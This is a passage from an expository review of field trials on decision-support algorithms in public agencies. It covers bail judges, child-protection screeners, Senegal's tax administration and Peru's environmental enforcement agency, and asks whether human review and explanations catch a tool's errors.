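The difference between the fields may be partly chance. On Imai and colleagues' counts, about 28 per cent of arrestees in the control group committed a new offence, and the PSA could have lowered that rate by as much as 17 per cent or raised it by as much as 12 per cent. The Colorado interval for injuries runs from a 6 to a 51 per cent reduction. The Dane County trial makes a reduction as large as 29 per cent unlikely, but a true reduction of 10 per cent would be compatible with both trials. The court trial also tested only one judge,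 as Grimon and Mills point out, and another judge might have used the same score better or worse. About 170 social workers took part in Grimon and Mills's trial.

The quality of the score probably does not explain much. The Colorado tool had an AUC of 0.76, and pretrial tools had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73 in the studies that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed. That gap is small, and the tools predict different outcomes for different groups of people. The Colorado teams also did not investigate more high-scoring children, so it is unclear how a slightly better ranking would have produced the benefit. A better ranking could matter more in Northampton, where supervisors acted on the highest scores.

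Staff in both places already had access to much of the information behind the score, and the Colorado workers could look up nearly all of it. The results may differ because the information in Colorado was harder to take in. A judge can read a short criminal record quickly, but anyone would struggle to combine several hundred facts about a family. The larger benefits in complicated Colorado cases fit this explanation but don't establish it, because those children were also at greater risk of harm, which left more room for improvement.

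The Colorado benefits were larger in long discussions, although a summary should help staff more when they are rushed. The long discussions were probably also about more difficult cases, so the effects of time and complexity are hard to separate. Having the score did not measurably shorten discussions. None of the trials randomly varied how long staff had to decide, so they can't show whether the same score would help staff more if they had less time.

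The choice of outcome does not fully explain why the court and child-protection results differ. Comparing a judge's error rate with children's injuries would be misleading, but Imai and colleagues also measured what arrestees later did and found little change. A better bail decision may affect later events less than a better decision about whether to investigate. Some people pay cash bail and go home, while others released on a signature stay in jail because another authority wants them held. A visit from a social worker, by contrast, might lead directly to help for a child in danger. Testing this explanation would require estimating how much each kind of decision changes what happens next, as well as how well staff predict it.

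These agencies also had help that many buyers of a tool would lack. The Colorado workers contributed to their tool's design, knew what it left out and practised on examples before the trial. Outside researchers then compared the results. Looking only at how closely staff followed the tool would have misled both places. In Dane County, agreement with the recommendation rose without a clear improvement in decisions. In Colorado, injuries appeared to fall even though investigations of high-scoring children stayed level.

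## Does an algorithm do better than staff where data and expertise are scarce?

The American courts and child-protection agencies had detailed records and experienced staff, but many public bodies in poorer countries lack one or the other. In two field experiments with Senegal's tax administration, an algorithm did better than officials at valuing property and worse at choosing which firms to audit. In both experiments the algorithm made the decision instead of advising an official, so the results compare the tool alone with people alone.

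### Valuing property in Dakar

Property owners in Senegal owe a yearly tax of 8.6 per cent of what their property could be rented for, with a reduction for people who live in their own homes. But the administration has hardly any reliable information about rents in Dakar, the capital, because most rental agreements are informal and families pass down many houses without paperwork. Officials have therefore had to ask the occupants or guess.

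Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, compared this practice with two algorithms during a census of 94 neighbourhoods with over 41,600 properties. The field officials were temporary employees with four days' training. In 47 randomly chosen neighbourhoods, they valued each property themselves. In the other 47, they recorded 18 features visible from the street, such as the type of cladding and the state of the fence, and a formula calculated the value:

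ln(value) = *a* + *b* ln(built area) + *c* × floors + effects of the 18 features + effect of the neighbourhood.

The researchers also applied a version without the 18 features to the same neighbourhoods. It needed nothing from the officials, since the ground area came from satellite images. (The number of floors still came from the researchers' own survey, but a version that ignored building height gave similar results.)

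For right answers, the researchers hired licensed property assessors, who valued 4,916 properties. The government would ideally use such assessors everywhere, but they cost ten times as much per day as its field officials. Their valuations served both to fit the formula and, for 2,289 properties in the census, as the benchmark:

| | Officials | Algorithm with officials' inputs | Algorithm without them |
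|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in average error | – | 45% | 56% |
| Typical tax rate, cheapest fifth (4.4% by law) | 3.8% | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Typical tax rate, most expensive fifth (8.6% by law) | 1.7% | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Average deviation from the typical tax rate | 143% | 60% | 46% |

When officials set the values, owners of the most expensive properties paid a lower rate than owners of the cheapest. The bill also depended heavily on which official visited. Differences between officials explained 34 per cent of the variation in errors, compared with 9 per cent when the same officials only entered property features into the formula.

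Knebelmann and colleagues found little sign that bribery led officials to undervalue expensive houses. They showed officials a photograph of an expensive property, with no owner present. The officials had nothing to gain from a low guess, but their average guess was 31 per cent of the market value. They also gave too little weight to size. Other things being equal, doubling a property's built area raised the assessors' valuation by about 43 per cent but the officials' by only about 28 per cent. The officials may have had little experience of expensive housing, since those who rented their homes paid rents near the very bottom of the market. Neither practice in the field nor a fact sheet on property values made them more accurate.

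### Why less information gave better valuations

In the researchers' test, the formula with the 18 features explained 90 per cent of the variation in values, and the simpler one 86 per cent. But the assessors had recorded the features used in that test. In the census, the temporary officials recorded them and made mistakes, especially about cladding, which has six categories that are hard for a layperson to tell apart.

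These mistakes outweighed the benefit of the extra information. The average error was 4.7 million CFA francs (about $8,500) with the officials' entries and 3.7 million with no entries. With the assessors' entries it would have been roughly 2.7 million, though that figure may be too low. The same assessors set the benchmark values, and someone impressed by a house might rate both its cladding and its value highly. Still, an administration that chose between the formulas by how well they fitted would have picked the less accurate one.

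Both algorithms tended to overvalue cheap properties. In the cheapest fifth, they typically set values about 24 per cent too high, while officials set them 17 per cent too low. A formula gives two houses of the same size on the same street similar values even if one is falling apart inside, so it tends to overvalue the worse one. An official can correct for that by meeting the owner or finding out the rent, and officials' accuracy on cheap properties was closer to the algorithm's when they had done so. But some of the officials' apparent advantage probably comes from setting low values everywhere, which makes them less likely to overvalue a cheap house.

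The algorithms were more accurate on average even in this group, because the officials' errors varied so much from house to house. Whether to use officials for the cheapest properties therefore depends on how much worse it is to overtax a poor owner than to undertax one. Knebelmann and colleagues suggest using officials for these properties if the government particularly wants to avoid overvaluation. The government would first have to predict which properties are cheap, and the researchers' own prediction misses 17 per cent of them.

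The researchers used the assessors' valuations both to fit the algorithm and to judge it, which could have favoured the algorithm. The results were almost the same on properties that had played no part in the fitting, so memorisation does not explain them. But this test could not detect a bias that all the assessors share, because the algorithm would copy it and the benchmark would contain it too. The researchers therefore also fitted formulas to values from surveys of owners and tenants. Although these values were much less precise, the formulas still tended to do better than the officials, but only the result for the median error was statistically significant.

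The simpler algorithm's better valuations raised the total amount billed by 68 per cent, but payments rose by only 15 per cent. Only about a quarter of owners paid, and making bills more accurate does little to change that share.

### Choosing firms to audit

In the second experiment, tax inspectors selected half of the audits in Senegal's annual programme, and the other half were selected using a formula that scored firms by risk. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the formula's selections were 17 percentage points less likely to be audited than the inspectors' choices, and that these audits detected 47 per cent less evasion. They were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

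The size of the gap in detected evasion is uncertain because it has changed greatly between versions of the study. A 2024 abstract published by NHH, a Norwegian business school, reported that the two methods detected similar amounts. In another version from 2025, Bachas and colleagues reported that the formula detected 89 per cent less. The 47 per cent figure is the latest, and it also appears in Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues (2026), *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats*. In a World Bank review of the same paper, Reyes Retana and Smith (2026) reran the code on the original data and reproduced every table and figure in the main text. That makes a calculation error less likely, but it doesn't settle which choices about the data and the analysis are best. In every version, inspectors carried out fewer of the formula's audits.

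Inspectors had to audit the firms the formula chose as well as those their own office nominated, so the experiment tested both how well the formula chose firms and whether inspectors would follow it. For full audits, the researchers gave inspectors the three main reasons the formula had picked each firm, according to the trial's registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity*. Inspectors could presumably tell these firms from their office's nominations. They might have skipped a firm because they knew it had nothing to hide, or because they preferred to pursue their own suspicions. Outright hostility to algorithms seems unlikely, since 80 per cent of inspectors said they favoured using data to select audits. Even so, IGC, a research centre that works on economic growth in developing countries, describes implementation as the main bottleneck.

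### Why the results differ

The two experiments differed in several ways that could each have affected the result:

| | Property valuation | Audit selection |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Temporary employees with four days' training | Skilled tax inspectors |
| Right answers used to build the algorithm | 4,916 valuations by assessors | None |
| What happened to the algorithm's choice | It became the value on the tax bill | An inspector had to act on it |
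| More successful | Algorithm | Inspectors |

Inspectors knew things that were not in the data. EDI's *Audit Selection under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, a project summary from an economic development research programme, mentions their knowledge of taxpayers' past behaviour and of common ways to evade tax. The property officials had no comparable knowledge of expensive houses.

Valuing property is also easier than detecting tax evasion. Neighbourhood and size account for most of a property's value, and a satellite image shows the size whether or not the owner cooperates. A firm that evades tax has good reason to make its records look normal, so the data may not contain signs of evasion.

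As Knebelmann and colleagues point out, the audit formula's designers could not observe evasion beforehand (the selective labels problem again), so they followed international practice instead of fitting the formula to Senegalese results. Assessors could not have measured evasion by looking at a few thousand firms from the street. The nearest equivalent is to audit randomly chosen firms, which is expensive. *How to target enforcement at scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, describes setting aside 10 per cent of the shorter desk audits for random selection. According to the registration, limited capacity ruled this out for full audits.

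The lack of right answers is probably not the whole explanation. Bachas and colleagues estimate that even a machine-learning model, which works out its own formula from past results, would have raised detected evasion only moderately. They attribute the result to the inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data. We can't tell from the two experiments how much each of these mattered, because they all differed between the two.

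The property and audit cases do show that "data and expertise are scarce" is too vague a description to predict whether an algorithm will help an institution. The property algorithm did well largely because it passed on the knowledge of experts whom the administration could not afford to send to every house, whereas the best available experts on audits were already on staff.

### Assigning cases in Peru

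Knowledge that an algorithm lacked also seems to have mattered at OEFA, Peru's environmental enforcement agency. Its legal analysts prepare cases against firms accused of breaking environmental rules, and a case lapses if they take too long. Managers normally assign the cases, but in 2023 OEFA and a consultant built an algorithm to do it. The algorithm was designed to get as many cases as possible completed in the time each analyst had, while spreading the work more evenly.

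*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a trial with 95 analysts and 1,405 cases. The trial randomly assigned each analyst to receive cases from either a manager or an algorithm. After adjustment for differences among cases and among analysts, the algorithm lowered the share of cases completed by the end of the year by 5 percentage points, from around 40 per cent.

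The evidence for this fall is fairly weak. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 10 points to no change, and without the adjustment the estimated fall is 4.3 points and far from statistically significant. Managers also had fewer analysts than usual to consider during the trial, so they may have assigned cases more carefully.

Timely completion probably fell because the algorithm less often gave difficult cases to the people best able to handle them. When managers assigned the cases, experienced analysts were 15 percentage points more likely than others to get a complex one. Under the algorithm, the difference was only 3 points, which could be due to chance. Nearly all of the fall in timely completion came from complex cases, although this pattern is also only weakly significant.

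Ferreira and Cermeño León emphasise what managers knew from working with their analysts, such as who wrote well and who was reliable under pressure. But the algorithm also didn't use each analyst's years of experience, which were in the agency's records. And it ran before OEFA had hired 34 of the analysts, so nobody could have supplied data on their strengths. A better algorithm, run later, might have matched cases to people almost as well as managers did. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against this tool than against automated assignment in general.

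The same software suggested completion dates, which the researchers showed for randomly selected cases. Showing a date raised timely completion by about 4 points. The gain appeared mainly in cases that managers had assigned, though that difference could be due to chance. Some of the overall gain may have come from analysts doing the cases with dates first and delaying the others.

### Trials bring their own experts

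Every field trial involved people who could evaluate the tool, because outside researchers designed the algorithm, measured its results, or did both. The trials are therefore weaker evidence about institutions that lack this expertise.

In Dakar, the researchers helped develop the software, hired the assessors, fitted the formulas and found that officials were entering the wrong cladding. Without them, the administration might have had no valuations to fit a formula to. Even with the formulas, it would have seen only that the version with 18 features fitted better, and would have had little reason to suspect that the other version worked better in practice.

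The Peruvian trial comes closer to showing what an institution does alone, because OEFA commissioned and ran the algorithm itself. OEFA generated many possible allocations and used the one with the highest projected productivity. Without the researchers, that projection might have been OEFA's main evidence that the tool worked. Comparing completion rates with the year before would not have helped much, because OEFA had just hired dozens of temporary analysts to clear a backlog, and their effect would have been mixed with the algorithm's.

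Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because it still compares usual practice with a tool that competent people have chosen, adjusted or at least watched. The same is true of the child-protection trials. An institution without such people will probably gain less on average, because it is more likely to start with an unsuitable tool and to keep using it after it fails.

The simpler property algorithm needs no judgement from the people who run it, so it gives the same answer whether or not a researcher is watching. An office in Dakar could keep using it for a while without much risk. But its formula includes an effect for each neighbourhood, which the researchers could estimate only because assessors had valued properties there. When the researchers fitted formulas without these effects, so as to apply them to neighbourhoods they had not used for fitting, the results were much less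 precise. An office in another city would need new valuations to use the algorithm, and so would Dakar once rents had changed enough.

Measuring how much the ability to evaluate a tool improves outcomes would take a different kind of trial. Researchers would give many offices the same tool and randomly assign some of them a person able to evaluate it. They would have to measure results in every office but withhold them from the offices without an evaluator, since sharing the results would give those offices the evaluation they are meant to lack. Withholding the results would be hard to justify if the tool turned out to be harming people.

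## Does human review catch the tool's errors?

In Senegal, the property algorithm's valuation went straight onto the tax bill. Most institutions instead have a staff member review a tool's recommendations, and many laws require this review. If an institution cannot evaluate its tool, the reviewer may be the only safeguard against the tool's mistakes.

### What the override rate leaves out

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 800 of them are right. Two offices use it, and the staff of each override 180 recommendations, or 18 per cent:

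| | Overrides in office A | Overrides in office B |
|---|---|---|
| 800 right recommendations | 60 | 120 |
| 200 wrong recommendations | 120 | 60 |

An office that always followed the tool would get 80 per cent of decisions right. Office A gets 86 per cent right and office B gets 74 per cent. A manager who knew only the override rate could not tell which office did better.

Office B's staff are not guessing. They override 30 per cent of the wrong recommendations and only 15 per cent of the right ones. They still do harm, because there are four times as many right recommendations to spoil. If *p* is the tool's accuracy, review makes decisions more accurate only if

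share of wrong recommendations overridden ÷ share of right recommendations overridden > *p* ÷ (1 − *p*).

If a tool is right 80 per cent of the time, staff must be more than four times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one for their review to help. If the tool is right 90 per cent of the time, they must be more than nine times as likely. These thresholds treat all mistakes as equally bad. A study can therefore find that staff are more likely to override wrong recommendations than right ones without showing that their review helps.

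Override rates also change for reasons unrelated to errors. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) found in *Budgeting Discretion* that caseworkers in St. Louis homelessness services shifted their overrides towards a type of housing when places in it had just come free. Overrides were also most common on Mondays and early in the financial year. The researchers had inferred the standard rule from past decisions, so caseworkers were not overriding a tool they could see, but overrides of a real tool could follow the same patterns.

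### Bail judges against an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested whether judges override an algorithm in the right cases. They studied 37,855 bail decisions by 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between 2016 and 2020. The judges saw risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain, which they could ignore. They overrode 12 per cent of release recommendations and 54 per cent of detain recommendations, or 18 per cent overall.

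A judge might override because she thinks the algorithm has misjudged a defendant, or because she is willing to release more people than its designers were. Only the first is an attempt to correct an error. To isolate it, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 per cent of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores. Let *M* be the share of released defendants who miss a court date or are arrested again. Then

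effect of the judge's discretion = *M*(judge) − *M*(algorithm at the same release rate).

A positive number means that the judge chose worse than the algorithm would have.

The last term is subject to the selective labels problem, because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained. To address this, the researchers used the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges almost at random. Some judges released nearly everyone with a score below a given level, so their cases show roughly how that whole group behaves when released. Where no judge released everyone, the researchers plotted misconduct against release rates across judges and extended the line to a release rate of 100 per cent. They repeated this for different score levels.

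About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. An estimated 69 per cent of judges, with a margin of error from about 40 to 97 per cent, did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random. In the abstract of the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies*, Angelova and colleagues repeat the 90 per cent figure and still describe most judges' overrides as no better than random.

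The researchers' figures show how judges could do worse than chance. The researchers estimate that 14.7 per cent of all defendants would commit misconduct if released, compared with 15.9 per cent of those whom judges did release. If the estimate is right, the defendants whom judges jailed were, on average, safer than those they released. Releasing everyone would therefore have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants, but it would have raised the number committing misconduct from about 132 to 147 per 1,000 defendants, because more of them would have been free.

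The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants with similar records. Experience, gender, race, politics and legal training did not distinguish them. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but the researchers compared eight characteristics, so one difference could easily have appeared by chance.

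The better judges seem to have differed from the weaker ones in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi divide such information into facts that help predict what someone will do, such as signs of remorse, and noise, such as the defendant's demeanour or the judge's tiredness. The weaker judges appear to have added noise. They gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases. When Angelova and colleagues surveyed the judges, the weaker ones attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the better ones to mental health, drug use and money. They call this part of their evidence suggestive.

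A court would struggle to use these findings to choose its reviewers. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, so the skill is real. But even with nearly 38,000 cases, the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the good ones reliably.

These judges also had little opportunity to learn anything that wasn't in the algorithm's data. They usually decided from a short report before the hearing, which generally took less than five minutes. The judge in Dane County, who required needless cash bail less often than following the risk score would have, had a police officer's account of each arrest. The two results are compatible because the Dane County score was stricter overall than the judge, whereas Angelova and colleagues removed differences in overall strictness by holding the release rate fixed.

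The city had also tested its algorithm on local defendants and updated it several times. An untested tool might be worse, so judges who override it might do better by comparison.

Making judges more accountable may not improve their review. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang report that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges returned to their usual habits afterwards. Recommendations may influence decisions partly by changing the consequences for the person who makes them. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without a recommendation and found that lenient recommendations raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. A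 judge who releases someone on official advice can perhaps expect less blame if the release goes wrong, which would be just as strong a reason to follow bad advice as good.

### Call screeners who saw the wrong score

A software fault in Allegheny County tested whether child-protection staff would catch errors in a risk score. Some time after introducing the score, the county discovered that the system had been misreading some families' records, often by entering a zero where there was a history. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff had seen with the scores they should have seen. Most were the same or close, but some were far off.

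The label "mandatory" marked high-scoring cases that staff could drop only with a supervisor's approval. Staff investigated 66 per cent of the cases with this label, and 57 per cent of those labelled by mistake. So they were more likely to drop a case when the label was wrong, but they still investigated most of the wrongly labelled families.

Staff coped better with scores that were too low. Among cases shown with a score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher, compared with around 30 per cent of the rest. They were about equally likely to investigate cases that should have had the mandatory label whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. Their concern seems to have been justified, since after the investigations social workers offered services to more than half of the families with underestimated scores in the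 11-to-15 range, and to 15 per cent of the others.

Staff could do this because they had the correct information, which made them more like a police officer with a fixture list than a bail judge with a one-page report. They had heard the call and could open the family records that the software was misreading.

The study is therefore good evidence that people can catch faulty data when they have another source of information. It is weaker evidence that they can catch the mistakes of a tool that is working properly. The "correct" score in the comparison was the same model's output with the right inputs, so it could also be wrong about a child. A worker may also have good reasons not to investigate a family with a high score, so the figures can't be used to count good and bad overrides the way the table above does.

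Staff also seem to have corrected individual cases without realising that the software had a fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have noticed the fault if the screen had shown the facts behind each score. Even with alert reviewers, an institution may learn nothing about its tool unless somebody collects the cases where they disagreed with it and looks for a pattern.

### Staff who are hard to sway

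Reviewers who pay little attention to a tool can protect people from its arbitrary errors. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They built two models that predicted admission about equally well and differed only in the past years they were trained on. Each model scored every applicant from 1 to 10, and admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random.

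The models gave different scores to 73 per cent of applicants, usually by one or two points. When officers saw the higher score instead of the lower one, those applicants' chance of admission was 0.42 percentage points higher, at about 4.4 rather than 4.0 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' judgement largely kept the arbitrary differences between the models from affecting admissions.

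The result is a little less reassuring than it looks. The 95 per cent confidence interval reaches about 1.1 percentage points, and with so few places available, an effect that size would improve an applicant's chances by more than a quarter. The experiment also can't show whether officers weighed the scores sensibly or never looked at them. Applicants with high scores did get in more often, but that would have happened either way, because the models had learned to predict the university's own choices. If the officers ignored the scores, they would have ignored accurate ones as well as inaccurate ones.

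In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of recorded meetings covering 207 reports of suspected maltreatment in Douglas County, Colorado. Some teams, chosen at random, could see a risk score from 1 to 20. They paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they said the tool relied too heavily on a family's past or missed context. The researchers found only two instances in which a high score changed a decision.

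The workers were not hostile to the tool, and their objection that it relies on a family's past was fair. But that objection applies to every case, including those the tool gets right. It gives staff a reason to disregard any score they disagree with, but no way to tell which scores are wrong. The transcripts don't show whether the workers' own judgments were better. Only 35 per cent of children with the highest score, 20, were removed from home within two years, so a team that kept to its decision despite a 20 was not necessarily making a mistake.

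A score's influence may fade over time. In another western county, the software could display a score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) uses this accidental difference to compare about 130,000 observations. Access to the score modestly reduced investigations of low-risk reports and had no effect on investigations of higher-risk ones. Its effect shrank over time, so how staff used the tool in its first few months was a poor guide to how they used it later.

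Some reviewers ignore the tool they are formally supposed to oversee. In *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 Pennsylvania judges about a sentencing tool and found that they overwhelmingly ignored it. After years of public criticism, the state's sentencing commission had reduced the tool to a recommendation on whether to seek additional information about a defendant. Judges called it "useless" and "a non-thing". Only 17 per cent of the judges Pruss approached agreed to talk, so the interviews may not represent the rest, but the commission also found no effect on sentences in its own early analysis.

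### Rules that require human oversight

Governments often accept a tool on the condition that a person reviews its output. Canada requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system, and Washington State allows some uses of facial recognition only with "meaningful human review". In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such laws, guidelines and other policy documents. He argues that they rest on an untested assumption, and that most research suggests people cannot reliably provide the oversight they require.

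If human review doesn't catch a tool's errors, requiring it makes the tool seem safer than it is. Agencies can then adopt tools they would otherwise have had to defend, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the seller can blame the clerk who approved the decision.

The bail study supports Green's first point. So does an experiment by Sele and Chugunova, which Lee and colleagues cite, in which people monitoring a tool were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate. Michigan's fraud system illustrates the second point, since the agency later reversed nearly half of the fraud findings in which staff had played some part. The Allegheny study is an exception, and it suggests that the information available to reviewers matters at least as much as a legal requirement to review.

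Defenders of human review can argue that it does more than catch errors, and Green himself sets out much of their case. Fixed rules can't anticipate every situation, and people affected by a decision should be able to find out about it and challenge it. A tool can also predict correctly but leave out something that ought to count. Lee and colleagues describe a study of sentencing in Virginia, where judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high risk scores. If youth is a reason for mercy as well as a predictor of reoffending, those overrides were not mistakes, even if they made the judges' predictions look worse. But the freedom to override a tool can also do harm. In Kentucky, judges overrode a recommended default to impose harsher bail conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

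The argument from appeal seems to me the strongest of these, but it supports a different kind of review.

Someone who appeals brings new information, such as the payslips that would have cleared people in Michigan and Australia. The official who hears the appeal then has a source of information other than the tool, as the Allegheny call screeners did. An official who approves hundreds of recommendations a day from the same data as the tool has no such source. The argument that human review keeps someone responsible is weaker when the reviewer cannot judge the tool, because the reviewer is then answerable for errors they had no way to find.

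Green would not hand decisions over to algorithms. He wants agencies to justify each tool in writing before they adopt it, with evidence that the planned human review works, and to get public approval. This puts the burden on the institution instead of the clerk. It would also stop an agency that can't produce such evidence from using a tool, even one that would have helped.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, keeps human oversight but gives more detail than most earlier rules about who should provide it. The relevant duties cover "high-risk" systems, including many tools for deciding on welfare benefits, university admissions and court cases, but the EU has postponed their start. Article 14 mainly requires companies to build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly,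 and disregard the output or stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The organisations must also follow the supplier's instructions and monitor how the systems perform.

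Requiring overseers to be competent addresses a gap identified in Green's critique, but neither article sets a test of competence or a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. The bail judges were trained in how the scores worked and had full authority to override them, yet nine in ten did worse than the algorithm. An institution that cannot measure how often its tool is right will also struggle to tell whether its overseer is effective. It can meet the wording of the rule by appointing someone with suitable qualifications, without knowing whether the review helps.

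### Does using a tool erode the skill needed to review it?

The Allegheny call screeners had learned to read family records before the county gave them a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether screeners hired afterwards would be as good at noticing a wrong score. They can't tell from their data, which end in December 2017, less than a year and a half after the county introduced the tool.

A study of colonoscopy offers more direct evidence that skill can fade, even among experienced doctors. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen, but where doctors still carried out some examinations without it. In the three months before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into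 cancer, in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they carried out without AI.

The fall is large enough to worry about and is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes that happened at the same time. Workload is an obvious possibility, because the study covers 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the centres adopted AI and 1,382, with and without AI, in the three months after. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers did not record. Comparing these centres with similar ones that did not use AI in the same months would have helped to separate the effect of AI from these other explanations.

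Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may have put less effort into examinations without it rather than lost skill. They could correct that as soon as they knew about it. Three months is also too short to show whether the effect would grow, level off or disappear.

An institution that can't evaluate its tool would struggle to notice if its staff were losing skill. They would agree with the tool more often, which could look like growing confidence in a good product. The institution could guard against this by having staff decide a small random share of cases before they see the tool's recommendation. This would keep them in practice and give the institution a record of their unaided judgement to compare with earlier years.

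## Do explanations help a non-expert to spot a wrong recommendation?

The call screeners in Allegheny County caught some wrong scores because they could open a family's records and see what the software had misread. Reviewers who have only the tool's output need another way to spot a wrong recommendation, and the usual proposal is for the tool to explain its recommendations. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review it, according to Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

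### Kinds of explanation

People use the word "explanation" for several different things, and only some of them give a reader anything to check. Suppose a benefits office has a tool that flags a claim as probably fraudulent:

| What the tool shows | Example | What a clerk can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Factors behind the score | Two employers, recent change of address | Whether those facts are true |
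| Highlighted part of an image | A coloured patch on a scanned payslip | Whether anything there looks odd |
| Confidence figure | 87 per cent | Nothing about this claim |
| Written reasons | A paragraph arguing that the claimant hid earnings | Any fact in it that the clerk can look up |
| Citation | A link to the employer's pay records | Whether the records show the earnings |

A list of the factors behind a recommendation can expose faulty data. If it shows several employers for a claimant who has had only one all year, the clerk can see the error. But when the facts are true, she can't tell from the list whether together they indicate fraud.

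A confidence figure can at least help her choose which claims to look at more closely, provided it is well calibrated. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that their model's raw confidence figures were poorly calibrated, and they corrected them using cases with known answers. An office that has never compared its tool's output with the right answers can't make that correction, or tell whether the seller has.

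Written reasons are harder to judge, because a language model can usually write an equally fluent paragraph for the opposite conclusion. The reasons may also not describe how the model reached its answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that this mismatch matters less than people think, because someone deciding a single case needs to know whether the answer is right, and even reasons made up afterwards are useful if they let her check the answer.

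A citation is the easiest kind of explanation to check, but it helps only if the cited passage settles the question. Fok and Weld give the example of a tool that says Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted biography that says so. Anyone who reads that sentence can accept the answer. In their second example, a tool labels a film review positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The quotation is accurate, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible, so a reader who looks only at the highlighted words will see support for the wrong answer.

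Fok and Weld mainly argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people check the answer. They list 29 tasks from earlier experiments. By their reckoning, the explanation did not allow checking in 24 of them, and it did not clearly produce synergy in any of these. Synergy occurred in three of the 24, but it also occurred there without explanations. In the other five tasks, the explanation allowed checking and synergy occurred every time. The split is so neat that it may partly reflect how Fok and Weld classified the explanations, which they did when the results of the experiments were already known.

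### The cost of checking

An explanation can help when checking it takes less effort than solving the case from scratch. Fok and Weld use the example of a maze. If a tool's answer is only that the maze has a way out, the user has to solve the maze herself or accept the answer unchecked. If the tool also draws the route, she can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall.

Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on how often the tool is wrong and how much harm its mistakes do. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reader catches and corrects, and *L* the cost of an error. Let *r* be the share of right recommendations that she rejects, *D* the cost of each such rejection, and *k* the cost of her time per case. Then

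value of checking per case = *e* × *c* × *L* − (1 − *e*) × *r* × *D* − *k*.

Suppose one recommendation in ten is wrong, an error causes a loss of 100, and the reader catches half of the errors. The first term is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5. If she catches only one error in ten, the term falls to 1.

Rejecting right recommendations can wipe out these gains. Suppose the reader also rejects 5 per cent of the right recommendations, and each rejection leads to a wrong decision that costs 100. These rejections cost an average of 4.5 per case, so the reader who catches half of the errors saves only 0.5 per case before the office pays for her time, and the one who catches a tenth of them does harm. If the office instead sends rejected claims to a second officer, who decides correctly at a cost of 10, these rejections cost only 0.45 per case. What an office does with rejected recommendations can therefore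 matter as much as the quality of its explanations.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the argument about effort with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI recommended the right one 80 per cent of the time. Some participants saw only the recommendation, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

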